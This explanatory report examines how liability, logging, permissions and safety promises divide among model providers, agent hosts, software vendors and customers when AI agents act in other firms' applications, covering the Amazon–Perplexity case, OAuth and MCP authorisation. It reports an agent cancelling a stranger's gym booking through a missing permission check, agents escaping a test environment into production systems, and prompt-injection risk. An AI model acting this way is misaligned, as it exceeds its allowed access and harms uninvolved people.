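# Who Is Responsible When an AI Agent Operates Another Company's Software

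## The firms involved and the four things to be divided

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and take a series of actions towards a goal its user sets. Many agents now do this inside other companies' applications, where they edit customer records, book classes, send messages and pay refunds. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Thirteen were platforms for automating business work, twelve were chat products and five worked mainly through a web browser. Almost all of them ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so a company often buys an agent from one firm while another supplies the model.

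At least three firms are involved when an agent acts in someone else's software. The model provider trains the AI model and supplies it, usually over a network. The agent host is the firm whose product runs the agent. It holds the credentials, calls the model and carries out the chosen actions. The application vendor built the software or website on which the agent acts. The customer is the person or organisation that instructs the agent and holds the account in the application. A third party is someone whom the agent's action harms and who has no contract with the firms involved.

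Other writers divide the chain of firms differently, and the meaning of "deployer" varies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a firm that adapts a model to a particular use, which is close to the agent host. The EU's AI Act uses it for the professional customer. A contract that assigns duties to "the deployer" without defining the word could mean either firm.

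An invented retailer pays an agent host $1,000 a month and the vendor of its customer-records application $2,000 a month. The host buys its model from a third firm. The retailer asks the agent to merge duplicate records and issue refunds for complaints. The agent wrongly merges 1,200 records and sends 300 mistaken refunds of $80. The refunds cost $24,000 and repairing the records costs $36,000, so the loss is $60,000, equal to five years of the host's fees or two and a half years of the vendor's.

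### One refund, step by step

An employee of the retailer types the instruction into the host's product. The retailer knows better than anyone further along the chain which complaints deserve money. It has already connected the agent to its account in the records application, often with an access token, a digital credential that lets a program act within stated limits without the password.

The host's software adds its own standing instructions, a list of the actions available to the agent and whatever it has read from the records so far, then sends all of this to the model provider. The provider can decline the request and has shaped how the model responds through training, but it knows little about the retailer. Reed and colleagues describe a general mismatch in which developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how people will use them, while users know the use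 but may not know the failures.

The model returns a request for an action and has no connection of its own to the customer records. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's current guide for developers, describes how this works for agents that operate a screen. The model names an action, such as a click at a given point, and the host's program performs it on a machine the host controls. The program then returns the result, often as a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model requests no more actions or the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Anthropic's sample program sets that limit at ten by default. A host whose agent must work through thousands of records will need a much higher limit, which removes some of the protection.

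The host is thus the last party that can stop a refund before it reaches the vendor. The model can request several actions in one reply, such as clicking on the amount field, typing "80" and clicking on "Refund". Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to place the check before each action. A check that runs only after the whole reply has been carried out would be too late to stop the refund.

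The vendor's application now receives a request to refund $80 to a particular customer. The vendor needs to establish whose account is acting and what that account may do to this particular record. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026), a study of how agents change attacks on websites, treats these as separate questions. The vendor can reject a refund above a set amount, or a merge of two records with different dates of birth, but it cannot tell that a complaint was about a different shop. Checking each call also doesn't establish whether the whole series is acceptable. In one case in the study, the agent completed an attack by adding preparatory calls that the user's request had left out.

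The result then returns through the host to the model. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded, without checking that it did. Anthropic's filters also scan what comes back, including screenshots, for prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads so that the agent obeys it as if the user had written it. The model provider can therefore examine some of what appears on the retailer's screen, although it never operates the application.

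| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer (the retailer) | Its instruction, and the results if someone looks | The instruction and the access it grants | The task, or the agent's access to the account |
| Agent host | The conversation, each requested action and each result | Standing instructions, available actions, approval checks | Any action before it runs |
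| Model provider | What the host sends to the model | The model's training and the provider's filters | Its own service; it cannot recall an action the host has already run |
| Application vendor | Calls, clicks and changes that reach its application | Functions, permission checks and business rules | Requests that break its rules, or the whole account |

A cloud company may sit between the host and the model provider. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells access to Claude. AWS's *Use computer use tools to automate GUI tasks with Amazon Bedrock models* describes the same procedure, in which the model returns actions and the buyer's program executes them. The cloud company adds another contract and perhaps another set of records, but the host still executes the actions.

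### Connectors and screen operation

A connector is an interface made for programs, which an agent uses to call an application's functions directly. The vendor usually decides which functions to offer. For example, it might let programs merge two records but not delete the whole database. It can also give a program narrower rights than the employee who connected it has.

Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that 20 of the 30 agents in the index supported. Under its design, the host keeps the full conversation and handles the user's consent, and the vendor's server receives only the context it needs for the call. This helps protect the retailer's privacy, but it also prevents the vendor from comparing a refund with the instruction that led to it.

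Screen operation is an agent's use of an application through the pages and buttons made for people, usually inside the customer's logged-in session. Hosts have good reasons to want it. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) says that it works with any application that has a graphical interface, including old ones that programs can't use any other way. Where a programming interface exists, it often covers far fewer actions than the web pages do, which *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) treats as a basic obstacle for agents that rely on such interfaces alone.

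*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes a test that illustrates the difference between operating software through a programming interface and through its web pages. ServiceNow, a business application, lets an administrator act temporarily as another user. An agent working through the programming interface called what looked like the right function and received a success code, but nothing changed because the feature depends on data held in the browser session. An agent using the web pages needed two clicks. Such tasks were a minority, and the agent using the web pages did not succeed at them more often overall.

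*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, warned that agents working through the screen bypass the authorisation controls built around programming interfaces. The checks the vendor applies to every account still work, so if an employee may not refund more than $100, neither may an agent in that employee's session. But the vendor often cannot tell which of them is clicking, and so cannot hold the agent to a stricter limit than the employee. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of the 30 agents published stable identifiers and network addresses by which a website could recognise them. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from.

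But a connector gives the vendor tight control only if the vendor has written limits into it. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* points out that an agent with a key that grants broad access to a programming interface can skip the password prompts and two-factor checks that would stop it on the web page.

The same agent may also use both routes in one task. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) observes that an agent can often make the same change by screen, typed command, programming interface or connector, and that the Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules do not link those routes. If the vendor caps refunds through its connector at $50, the retailer's agent can still send $80 from the refund page unless the vendor also enforces the cap there, or in the part of the application that pays refunds however they are requested. Judging an arrangement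 therefore requires knowing where each limit is enforced.

### Liability, logging, permissions and safety guarantees

"Who is responsible?" is too coarse a question for the retailer's $60,000. It runs together four matters that the parties can settle separately.

Liability determines who pays for the loss. The retailer bears it at first, because the refunds left its account and its records need repair, but it may be able to recover the money from someone else.

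Logging is about who records what happened. The host is well placed to keep the instruction, the model's replies and the actions it ran. The vendor can log which records changed and under whose account. An investigator needs both sets of logs to connect a bad merge with its cause.

Three firms set the agent's permissions. The retailer grants access, the host can make fewer actions available than the retailer's account allows, and the vendor decides what its application will accept. A failure by one firm may do no harm if another has set a tighter limit.

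Safety guarantees are promises about behaviour. A model provider might promise to train its model to resist planted instructions, and a host might promise that a person will approve every refund. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) starts from the principle that no party can make a promise on behalf of another. This is too strict for commercial contracts, since a host can agree to pay if its supplier's model fails. But the principle is sound engineering, because the host cannot ensure that the model behaves as promised and can only choose whether to act on its output.

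Much of the disagreement about responsibility comes from mixing these matters. Burgess traces who could have accepted or refused at each step, and concludes that the agent software is the focal point and its owner is ultimately responsible. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, holds in its 2026 *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that organisations that use agents remain accountable for what the agents do. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law scholar Anat Lior argues that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for firms that host and deploy the models. All three positions can hold in the same case, because Burgess is writing about control over actions, IMDA about governance inside the organisation that uses the agent, and Lior about who should pay.

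A gym booking in Australia shows how widely the four can be divided. In August 2026, *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reported that a man named Andrew had asked OpenClaw, an agent program running on Anthropic's Claude, to book him into a popular class. The agent found a flaw that let it reserve classes months earlier than the booking software normally allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent then found that nothing prevented one user from cancelling another's reservation, and removed a stranger from the list.

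The booking software lacked a permission check. The public explanation of the flaw came from the agent. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its message to Andrew, which said that the interface had "zero authorisations checks" on such cancellations and that the agent had tested this on the person in first place. Any promise that the agent would leave other people's bookings alone would have had to come from Anthropic, OpenClaw's developers or whoever set the program up. Who pays is a separate question, and the gym-goer who lost the place had no say in any of these choices. The agent could not put the person back, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber-security agency. ASD advised users to have a person review and approve what an agent does, particularly where other people may be affected, and advised firms that develop online services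 to scan for vulnerabilities and authenticate their users properly.

### When one firm fills two roles

OpenAI is both the model provider and the agent host for ChatGPT Agent. It trains the model and runs the virtual computer the agent works on, so it can adjust the model's training and the approval checks together. Staufer and colleagues note that most chat agents lack this advantage because they depend on another firm's model. OpenAI has limited control over the outside websites that its agent visits.

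HubSpot, which sells customer-records software, is both vendor and host because its Breeze agents run inside its own application. The agents use models from OpenAI. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, treat agents that established software firms add to their own applications as a distinct part of the market, alongside services built around agents from the start. A vendor that hosts the agent can access both the conversation and the resulting changes, so it doesn't have to guess whether a click came from a person. It may still leave important choices to the customer. Breeze asks for approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

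Customers can become hosts too. People commonly run OpenClaw, which is open-source, on their own computers. Anyone who does so takes over the host's work of holding credentials and limiting actions, probably without thinking of it that way. A retailer that builds its own agent takes on the same work but has more staff to do it.

Some customers use overlapping roles to contain risk. The drug company MSD, one of the case studies in IMDA's framework, subscribes to software with built-in agents and by default confines each agent to its own vendor's systems. The invented retailer could do the same by buying its agent from the records vendor. It could then question one firm about both the agent's actions and the changed records, but the model might still come from a company with which it has no contract.

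## Finding out whether the application vendor allows the agent

A retailer that buys its agent from the vendor of its records application can assume that the vendor allows that agent. If the retailer connects an outside agent, its own consent may not be enough, because the vendor sets the conditions for using the application. The retailer needs to check the vendor's terms and find out what the vendor could do about a breach. In the United States, what a vendor could do changed in August 2026, when a federal appeals court sided with the AI company Perplexity against Amazon.

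### What the terms can require

In September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its shop. It showed shoppers a popup that read: "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon added that its customers had agreed to those conditions. It thus treats the agent's visit as a breach of a contract that the shopper accepted, even though Meta built the agent.

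Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, and Meta declined. Lara Hendrickson, an Amazon spokesperson, said that applications that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. She compared them to food-delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and online travel agencies, which deal with airlines. On this view, Amazon could turn away an agent even if it had the shopper's permission and identified itself honestly.

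Amazon also complained, more narrowly, that Meta had never disclosed that Muse would visit the shop, that the agent did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. It accused Muse of scraping account data and bypassing the personalised parts of its pages. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because secure storage lets it use them without seeing them. That addresses the concern that the model could read a password, but not a vendor's objection to another company holding the password at all.

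Some restrictions are not in the terms that customers accept. Websites publish instructions for crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically, but a crawler's operator can choose to ignore them. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had added a rule against ChatGPT-User, which fetches live information for people using ChatGPT. Amazon had already excluded the crawler that gathers training material for OpenAI's models. In September, TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well as Meta's.

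For business software, the relevant conditions may be split between two contracts. The retailer's subscription agreement covers its employees and its account, while the vendor's developer terms cover whoever builds on the vendor's connector, usually the agent host. The host may have permission to use the connector but not to operate the pages made for people. A ban on sharing passwords may also apply to an agent, even if the vendor wrote it long before anyone sold agents.

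| Point to look for | What it could mean for the retailer's refund agent |
|---|---|
| Who may log in | If every login must belong to a named employee, the agent may need an account of its own |
| Identification | If automated visitors must identify themselves, an agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser breaks the terms |
| Permitted route | If programs may use only the connector, the agent may not open the refund page, even in a session that an employee started |
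| Consent | If the vendor requires written consent, the retailer needs to know whether it or the host must obtain it, and for which agents |
| Responsibility for a breach | If the account holder answers for everything under its login, the vendor can pursue the retailer for what the host's agent did |

If the terms don't mention agents, it is harder to tell whether the vendor allows them. The retailer can argue that the agent is simply a new way of using an account it already pays for, but the vendor may not agree, and it can usually change its terms.

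### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet, Perplexity's web browser, includes an optional agent called the Assistant, which can search for products and buy them in a user's Amazon account. Comet works by screen operation but splits the work between two places, and the later court decisions depend on that split.

The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* describes how the Assistant works. When the user asks it to shop, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, which go to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site, and the browser on the user's machine follows them, so each request to Amazon comes from the user's computer. The court wrote, as quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs both the user's direction and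 Perplexity's instructions.

Perplexity is the agent host here, although part of its product runs on someone else's computer. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in violation of Amazon's terms.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Amazon had asked Perplexity to stop using shopping agents about a year before the dispute became public, and that Perplexity had agreed. Perplexity started again with its Comet browser. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter and then sued in November 2025. Amazon had clearly objected, so the courts had to deal with an agent that the user had authorized but the vendor had prohibited.

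### The March injunction and *Power Ventures*

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law that is a criminal statute but also lets some victims sue. According to Cooley, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, and thereby obtained information. It also had to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon added a claim under a similar California statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

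On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction. Such an order restrains a defendant before trial, and a court grants it partly based on who is likely to win. According to FindLaw's summary, she reasoned that Perplexity, through Comet, had entered users' accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's.

The law firm Jones Day (2026) described this as extending the principle of *Facebook v. Power Ventures* to AI agents. Power Ventures ran a website that brought a person's social-media accounts together. Facebook users gave Power access to their accounts, and Power used that access to send promotional messages through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's network address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

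In 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, held that Power acted without authorisation once it received Facebook's letter, even though Facebook's users had given it permission. Facebook met the $5,000 threshold by counting the time its employees spent investigating and responding. The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. A vendor relying on the case therefore needs something beyond its standard terms, such as a letter telling a particular company to stop.

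Amazon had sent such a letter, so the comparison was natural. If the comparison held, any vendor in those states could bar an agent host by sending it a letter, and a host that continued would risk liability under a criminal statute, even if its customers wanted it to continue.

The injunction never took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), the Ninth Circuit paused it in the week it was due to start and kept it on hold during the appeal.

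### The reversal of August 4

A Ninth Circuit panel vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026. The judges were Milan D. Smith Jr., who wrote the opinion, Eric C. Tung and John Charles Hinderaker (SCC Online, 2026). According to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

The panel first took "access" to mean entering a computer system itself, then asked who had entered Amazon's. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which the judges read as a person or a company. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the central passage: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". The user had employed that tool to carry out specific acts on Amazon's site, so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

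If the Assistant is a tool, the software itself is not the one who enters. Perplexity still could be, because the word "whoever" covers companies, so the panel needed a reason to treat the user as the one using the tool. It relied largely on how the data travelled. Everything passed through the user's computer, so Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook's platform without first passing through a user's machine.

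The judges also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in favour of the accused. They worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an agent, which many were starting to do.

The California claim failed for much the same reason. The CDAFA defines "access" more broadly than the federal law does, to include instructing a computer or causing output from it. Amazon had a better argument here because Perplexity's servers wrote the instructions that eventually produced requests to Amazon. But the panel held that the question is still who accesses the computer or causes the access, and it again identified that person as the user.

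The panel then considered the harm on each side. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a shopper, but the judges found this weak and abstract as evidence of irreparable harm. Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not persuade them either. Judge Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

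*Power Ventures* remains good law because the panel distinguished it and did not overrule it. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court looked at who had accessed Amazon's computers and did not focus on whether Perplexity had authorisation. If a host accesses a vendor's computers itself, the vendor can still argue that its refusal outweighs the customer's consent.

### What the ruling leaves open

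The panel was estimating Amazon's chances on an early record, and its ruling binds only the federal courts of the western states. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) calls the ruling an early and influential guidepost for retailers. The panel confined its holding to "access" under the two statutes and to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon, and said it was not creating a new legal regime for agents.

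Where the agent runs may change the result. If the retailer's host runs a browser in its own data centre, logs in to the records application with a stored password and presses "Refund" there, the vendor receives the request from the host's machine instead of the user's computer. The fact that protected Perplexity is then missing. ChatGPT Agent, which works on a virtual computer that OpenAI runs, is closer to this arrangement than to Comet. Cooley advises developers that agents carry more risk if they do not route their traffic through the user's computer. The same caution applies to a connector that links the host's servers to the vendor's, although the vendor has normally issued the connector's access token and so has given some authorisation.

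Greater autonomy could also matter. A Comet user asked for particular acts on a particular site, whereas the retailer might set its agent to start automatically when a complaint arrives, decide how much to refund and pay it overnight. It would then be less clear that an employee is using a tool to enter the application. The panel acknowledged that a company exercising more control over its agent might itself be accessing a site, but it did not say how much control that would take.

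In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman relates the problem to older disputes about who performs an act online. In *Cablevision*, a company offered customers a video recorder that ran on the company's equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), as Goldman understands it, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for grabbing scarce tickets and relayed their requests through many network addresses. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories.

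These cases support different conclusions about an agent that runs on the host's servers. *Cablevision* suggests that the user can be the one acting even when the company owns the machine. *RMG* suggests that a supplier's continuing help can make it liable. Goldman expects courts to examine exactly what each agent company does for its users, with inconsistent results and high defence costs. A host therefore cannot safely assume that the Comet ruling protects it just because a customer typed the first instruction.

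A vendor can still bring contract and tort claims. A vendor that sues a host for breach of contract must show that the host agreed to the terms, perhaps by opening an account or registering as a developer. If only the customer agreed, the vendor might argue that the host knowingly induced the customer to break the agreement. The vendor can make either argument without showing that the host "accessed" anything in the CFAA's sense.

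Customers are the most directly exposed to contract claims, since they accepted the terms. The panel preserved "Amazon's ability to regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service" in a footnote. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring anti-hacking claims against users too, since the court has named them as the ones who access Amazon's computers. An ordinary customer has a better defence than Power Ventures had, because the customer holds a valid account. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not exceed authorised access merely by making improper use of information they are allowed to obtain. It did not decide whether a limit written only in a contract can restrict what access is authorised. A customer who gets around a block after the vendor has refused the agent is in a weaker position.

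Account suspension is probably a bigger worry for the retailer than a lawsuit. The vendor can suspend the account much faster than it can sue, and a retailer that loses access to its customer records may have to stop serving customers that day.

### Security, control and advertising

Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports Amazon's security complaints that Perplexity failed to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and that it sent sensitive data to its own servers. The second complaint is about the screenshots, which can show a home address or past orders from a logged-in account. Once a screenshot leaves the user's machine, Amazon cannot see or control how Perplexity stores it.

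Amazon also claims a broader right to decide who does business on its site and how. It said Comet produced a "degraded shopping and customer service experience". In August it told the Ninth Circuit that the panel had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for powerful and potentially destructive agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026).

Perplexity replied that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). It called Amazon's reading an "alarming expansion" of a law that Congress had aimed at conduct like breaking and entering. It also accused Amazon of caring more about advertising than security, since an agent does not look at sponsored products as a person would. Amazon disputed this, but the motive is plausible because SiliconANGLE put the advertising revenue at risk in the tens of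 billions of dollars, and Amazon has its own shopping assistant that keeps people on its pages.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sided with Perplexity on the meaning of the statute. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the AI research group EleutherAI joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). After the ruling, EFF said the panel was right legally and technically because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Browser makers have an interest in that principle because every browser sends requests on its user's behalf, and its maker would face a serious problem if each website could treat those requests as the maker's own.

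*Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) came from a second group of supporters that included the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The institute said the group had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of the anti-hacking laws.

Amazon's security concern deserves more weight than the outcome in court suggests. The panel found Amazon's evidence unconvincing on this record, but it did not find that agents in logged-in accounts are safe. An agent that obeys a prompt injection could place orders the customer never wanted, and the vendor would have to help sort them out. An agent that Amazon had approved could make the same mistake, so the risk justifies requirements about identification, data handling and testing more readily than it justifies a veto over every competitor's agent.

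Perplexity's position also creates a problem for users. If the user is the visitor, the user bears the consequences of breaking the site's rules, usually without having read them or knowing how the agent works. Goldman sees trade-offs whichever way courts rule. Websites that enforce more contractual barriers could make everyday browsing legally risky, but server operators need some power to refuse unwanted traffic, though they tend to claim more than they need.

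### The case since August

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* quotes Amazon calling Comet "uniquely reckless". The court refused on September 10, and the ruling stands.

On September 21, the day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin describes both moves as relying on contract law instead of hacking law, an option the panel had left open. Amazon also alleges that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The allegation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet communicates, because the panel's conclusion depends on those facts. No decision on the amended complaint appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

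Vendors can still block agents in practice. The August ruling removed an order against Perplexity but did not require Amazon to admit any agent. A host could win a legal dispute over the meaning of "access", and its customers might still find its agent blocked by the shop they want to use.

### Checks before connecting an agent

For the invented retailer, these checks belong before the first login:

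1. Collect the vendor's current subscription agreement, acceptable-use rules and developer terms, and read them against the five points in the table above. Save dated copies, because the vendor may later change the wording.

2. Ask the host in writing where its agent runs and whether requests reach the vendor from the retailer's computers or the host's. If the agent uses both a connector and the screen, the retailer needs an answer for each.

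3. Ask how the agent identifies itself to the vendor. The technical method matters less at this stage than whether the vendor can tell the agent from an employee and has agreed to what it sees.

4. Find out what leaves the account. The host should explain whether it receives screenshots, where it keeps passwords and how long it holds either. Banks may have their own rules about sharing login details, so permission from the records vendor doesn't extend to a bank account the agent also uses.

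5. Ask whether the vendor has ever told the host to stop. Perplexity agreed to an earlier request from Amazon and then resumed with a new product, so the retailer should ask about the host's previous agents as well as the current one.

6. Where the terms forbid the agent or leave the matter unclear, obtain the vendor's written consent from someone with authority to give it. The consent should name the host, the account, the permitted route and the actions, including refunds and merges. "You may use AI tools" would leave most of the retailer's questions unanswered.

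7. Require the host to stop the agent when the vendor blocks it. An agent that treats a block as one more obstacle may look for a way around, much as the gym-booking agent exploited a missing permission check. The host should not disguise the agent or switch network addresses to get back in.

8. Work out how the business would run if the vendor suspended the account tomorrow. The retailer should keep a recent export of its customer records somewhere the vendor does not control, and make sure that employees can still issue refunds by hand.

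## Giving the agent permissions in another firm's application

Once the records vendor has agreed to allow the agent, the retailer has to decide what the agent may do in the vendor's application. The crudest method is to give the host an employee's password. The agent can then do whatever that employee can do until someone changes the password. Connectors usually use OAuth instead, a standard that lets a customer give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

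### An OAuth grant, step by step

Suppose the retailer connects its refund agent to the vendor's connector. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the version of OAuth that agents use for such connections.

1. The host identifies its program to the vendor. It may have registered in advance, or it may publish a description of the program at a web address that the vendor's systems can read.

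2. The program calls the connector without an access token. The connector refuses, and its reply shows where to ask for authorisation and, ideally, what scope the call needs. The scope is the list of actions and data that a token covers. OAuth writes it as short labels, such as "refunds:create", and the vendor decides what each label allows.

3. The host asks for access by opening an authorisation page in an employee's browser. The page belongs to the vendor or to a firm that manages logins for it.

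4. The employee logs in on that page, reads what the host is asking for and consents. The host never receives the password.

5. The vendor's authorisation server issues the token. It first sends a one-time code through the browser, which the host's program exchanges for the access token. The program must also present a secret it created at the start, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it alone. The server may add a refresh token, with which the host can get new access tokens without asking the employee again.

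6. The host attaches the access token to every call, and the connector checks it each time.

The model provider is not involved in this exchange. The host can keep the token in its own systems and send the model only the results of each call.

Who consents matters as much as what the consent page says. An employee who connects an agent to try it out may be granting access to every customer's record. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (rohitraj.tech, 2026) describes an extension released in June 2026 that lets a company's identity provider, the service behind its staff logins, grant access to all approved connectors when an employee logs in. An administrator, who probably knows more about the risks, then makes the decision, but one careless approval affects the whole staff.

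The retailer can usually revoke access from a page in the vendor's application that lists connected programs. The vendor can also revoke it, and the host can give up its own token. Some connectors check a token's signature and expiry date without checking with the authorisation server that it is still valid, so a revoked token may work until it expires.

Revoking access also doesn't retrieve data that the host has already copied. In *EqualAI CEO*, Vogel (2026) recounts a press report about a tester of the personal assistant Instinct who received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account. A token that still worked or a stored copy of her mail could explain it. A retailer that disconnects an agent therefore also needs the host to delete its copies.

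### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has become the usual standard for connectors. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits at more than 400 million. Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) describes the authorisation changes in the current version, dated July 28, 2026, as clarifications of long-standing OAuth practice. For example, the host's program must now check which authorisation server sent a reply whenever the reply includes that information.

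In the protocol, "client" means a component of the host's product and "server" means the connector. The vendor often runs the connector, but another firm can run it instead.

Each token works at one named connector. The host must name that connector both when it asks for authorisation and when it collects the token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the connector to reject any token that the authorisation server did not issue for it. A token for the retailer's calendar should therefore not give access to the retailer's customer records.

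A connector must not forward the host's token. A small software firm whose connector calls the vendor's programming interface needs a separate token from the vendor. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that if the connector forwards the host's token, the host could get around the connector's limits, someone with a stolen token could use the connector as a relay, and requests might appear in the vendor's logs under the wrong program.

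The rule on consent is much harder to apply. The Model Context Protocol overview requires the host to obtain the user's explicit consent before it calls any function, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. Read literally, the rule would require 300 approvals for the retailer's 300 refunds, and few people would read them all. A host may offer a standing approval instead. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), points out that the operator of an approved connector can often change what it does without triggering a new consent request.

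The protocol leaves much else to the firms that build hosts and connectors. Authorisation is optional, and the NSA found that many implementations omitted authentication. The agency also complained in May that the protocol did not govern how tokens expire, renew or end. The July version recommends but does not require short-lived access tokens, and it doesn't specify which of the retailer's employees may revoke one. Akamai, a security company, said the new version removes some old weaknesses, such as the hijacking of protocol sessions, but warned that developers must build critical security boundaries themselves.

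The default scope is a less obvious problem. If a connector doesn't indicate which labels a call needs, the host's program asks for every label the connector publishes. The Model Context Protocol guidance leaves the choice of permissions to the user and the authorisation server because a general-purpose program can't judge which ones a particular business needs. But it also lists publishing every possible label as a common mistake. If a vendor makes that mistake and doesn't indicate which labels a call needs, the retailer's employee will see a request for every possible permission.

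Under the July version of the protocol, a connector that refuses a call should list the missing permissions, and the host should then ask the user for a broader token. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that the protocol does not specify what happens when an agent needs authority it lacks. But the protocol does not determine whether the agent ought to have that token. The retailer also should not assume that its agent will stop and ask, because an agent may find a way around the refusal. AGNTCY describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents exploited an unknown flaw to escape their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

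### Handing work to another agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for one agent to give a task to another. It reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026. Before refunding the customer, the retailer's agent might use it to ask a courier company's agent whether the parcel arrived.

The courier publishes an Agent Card, a public file that describes its agent. According to Tyk's *A2A security*, the card lists the agent's skills and the authentication methods it accepts. The retailer's host reads the card, gets a suitable credential and sends the task. The courier's agent does the work with its own tools and returns an answer.

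The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes agents that cooperate without access to each other's internals. This protects the courier's business secrets, but the retailer's host can't inspect how the courier's agent reached its answer.

The courier also has to distinguish between two identities. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that the program making the call may be a coordinating service acting for an end user. Even if the courier recognises the host, it may still need to check that the parcel belongs to the retailer. The retailer's host should not send its customer-records token with the question. If the courier's agent needs access to those records, it should get its own token with a narrower scope.

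### Naming both the customer and the agent

Vendors need a way to distinguish an employee from an agent that acts for the employee. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, provides one. The host sends the customer's token and proof of the agent's identity to the authorisation server, and receives a new token that names the employee in its subject entry and the agent in its actor entry.

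The standard distinguishes delegation, in which the receiving system can tell the agent from the employee, from impersonation, in which it cannot. When one agent hands work to another, the token can also list the earlier agents, but the vendor must base its decision only on the subject (the employee) and the current actor (the agent now doing the work).

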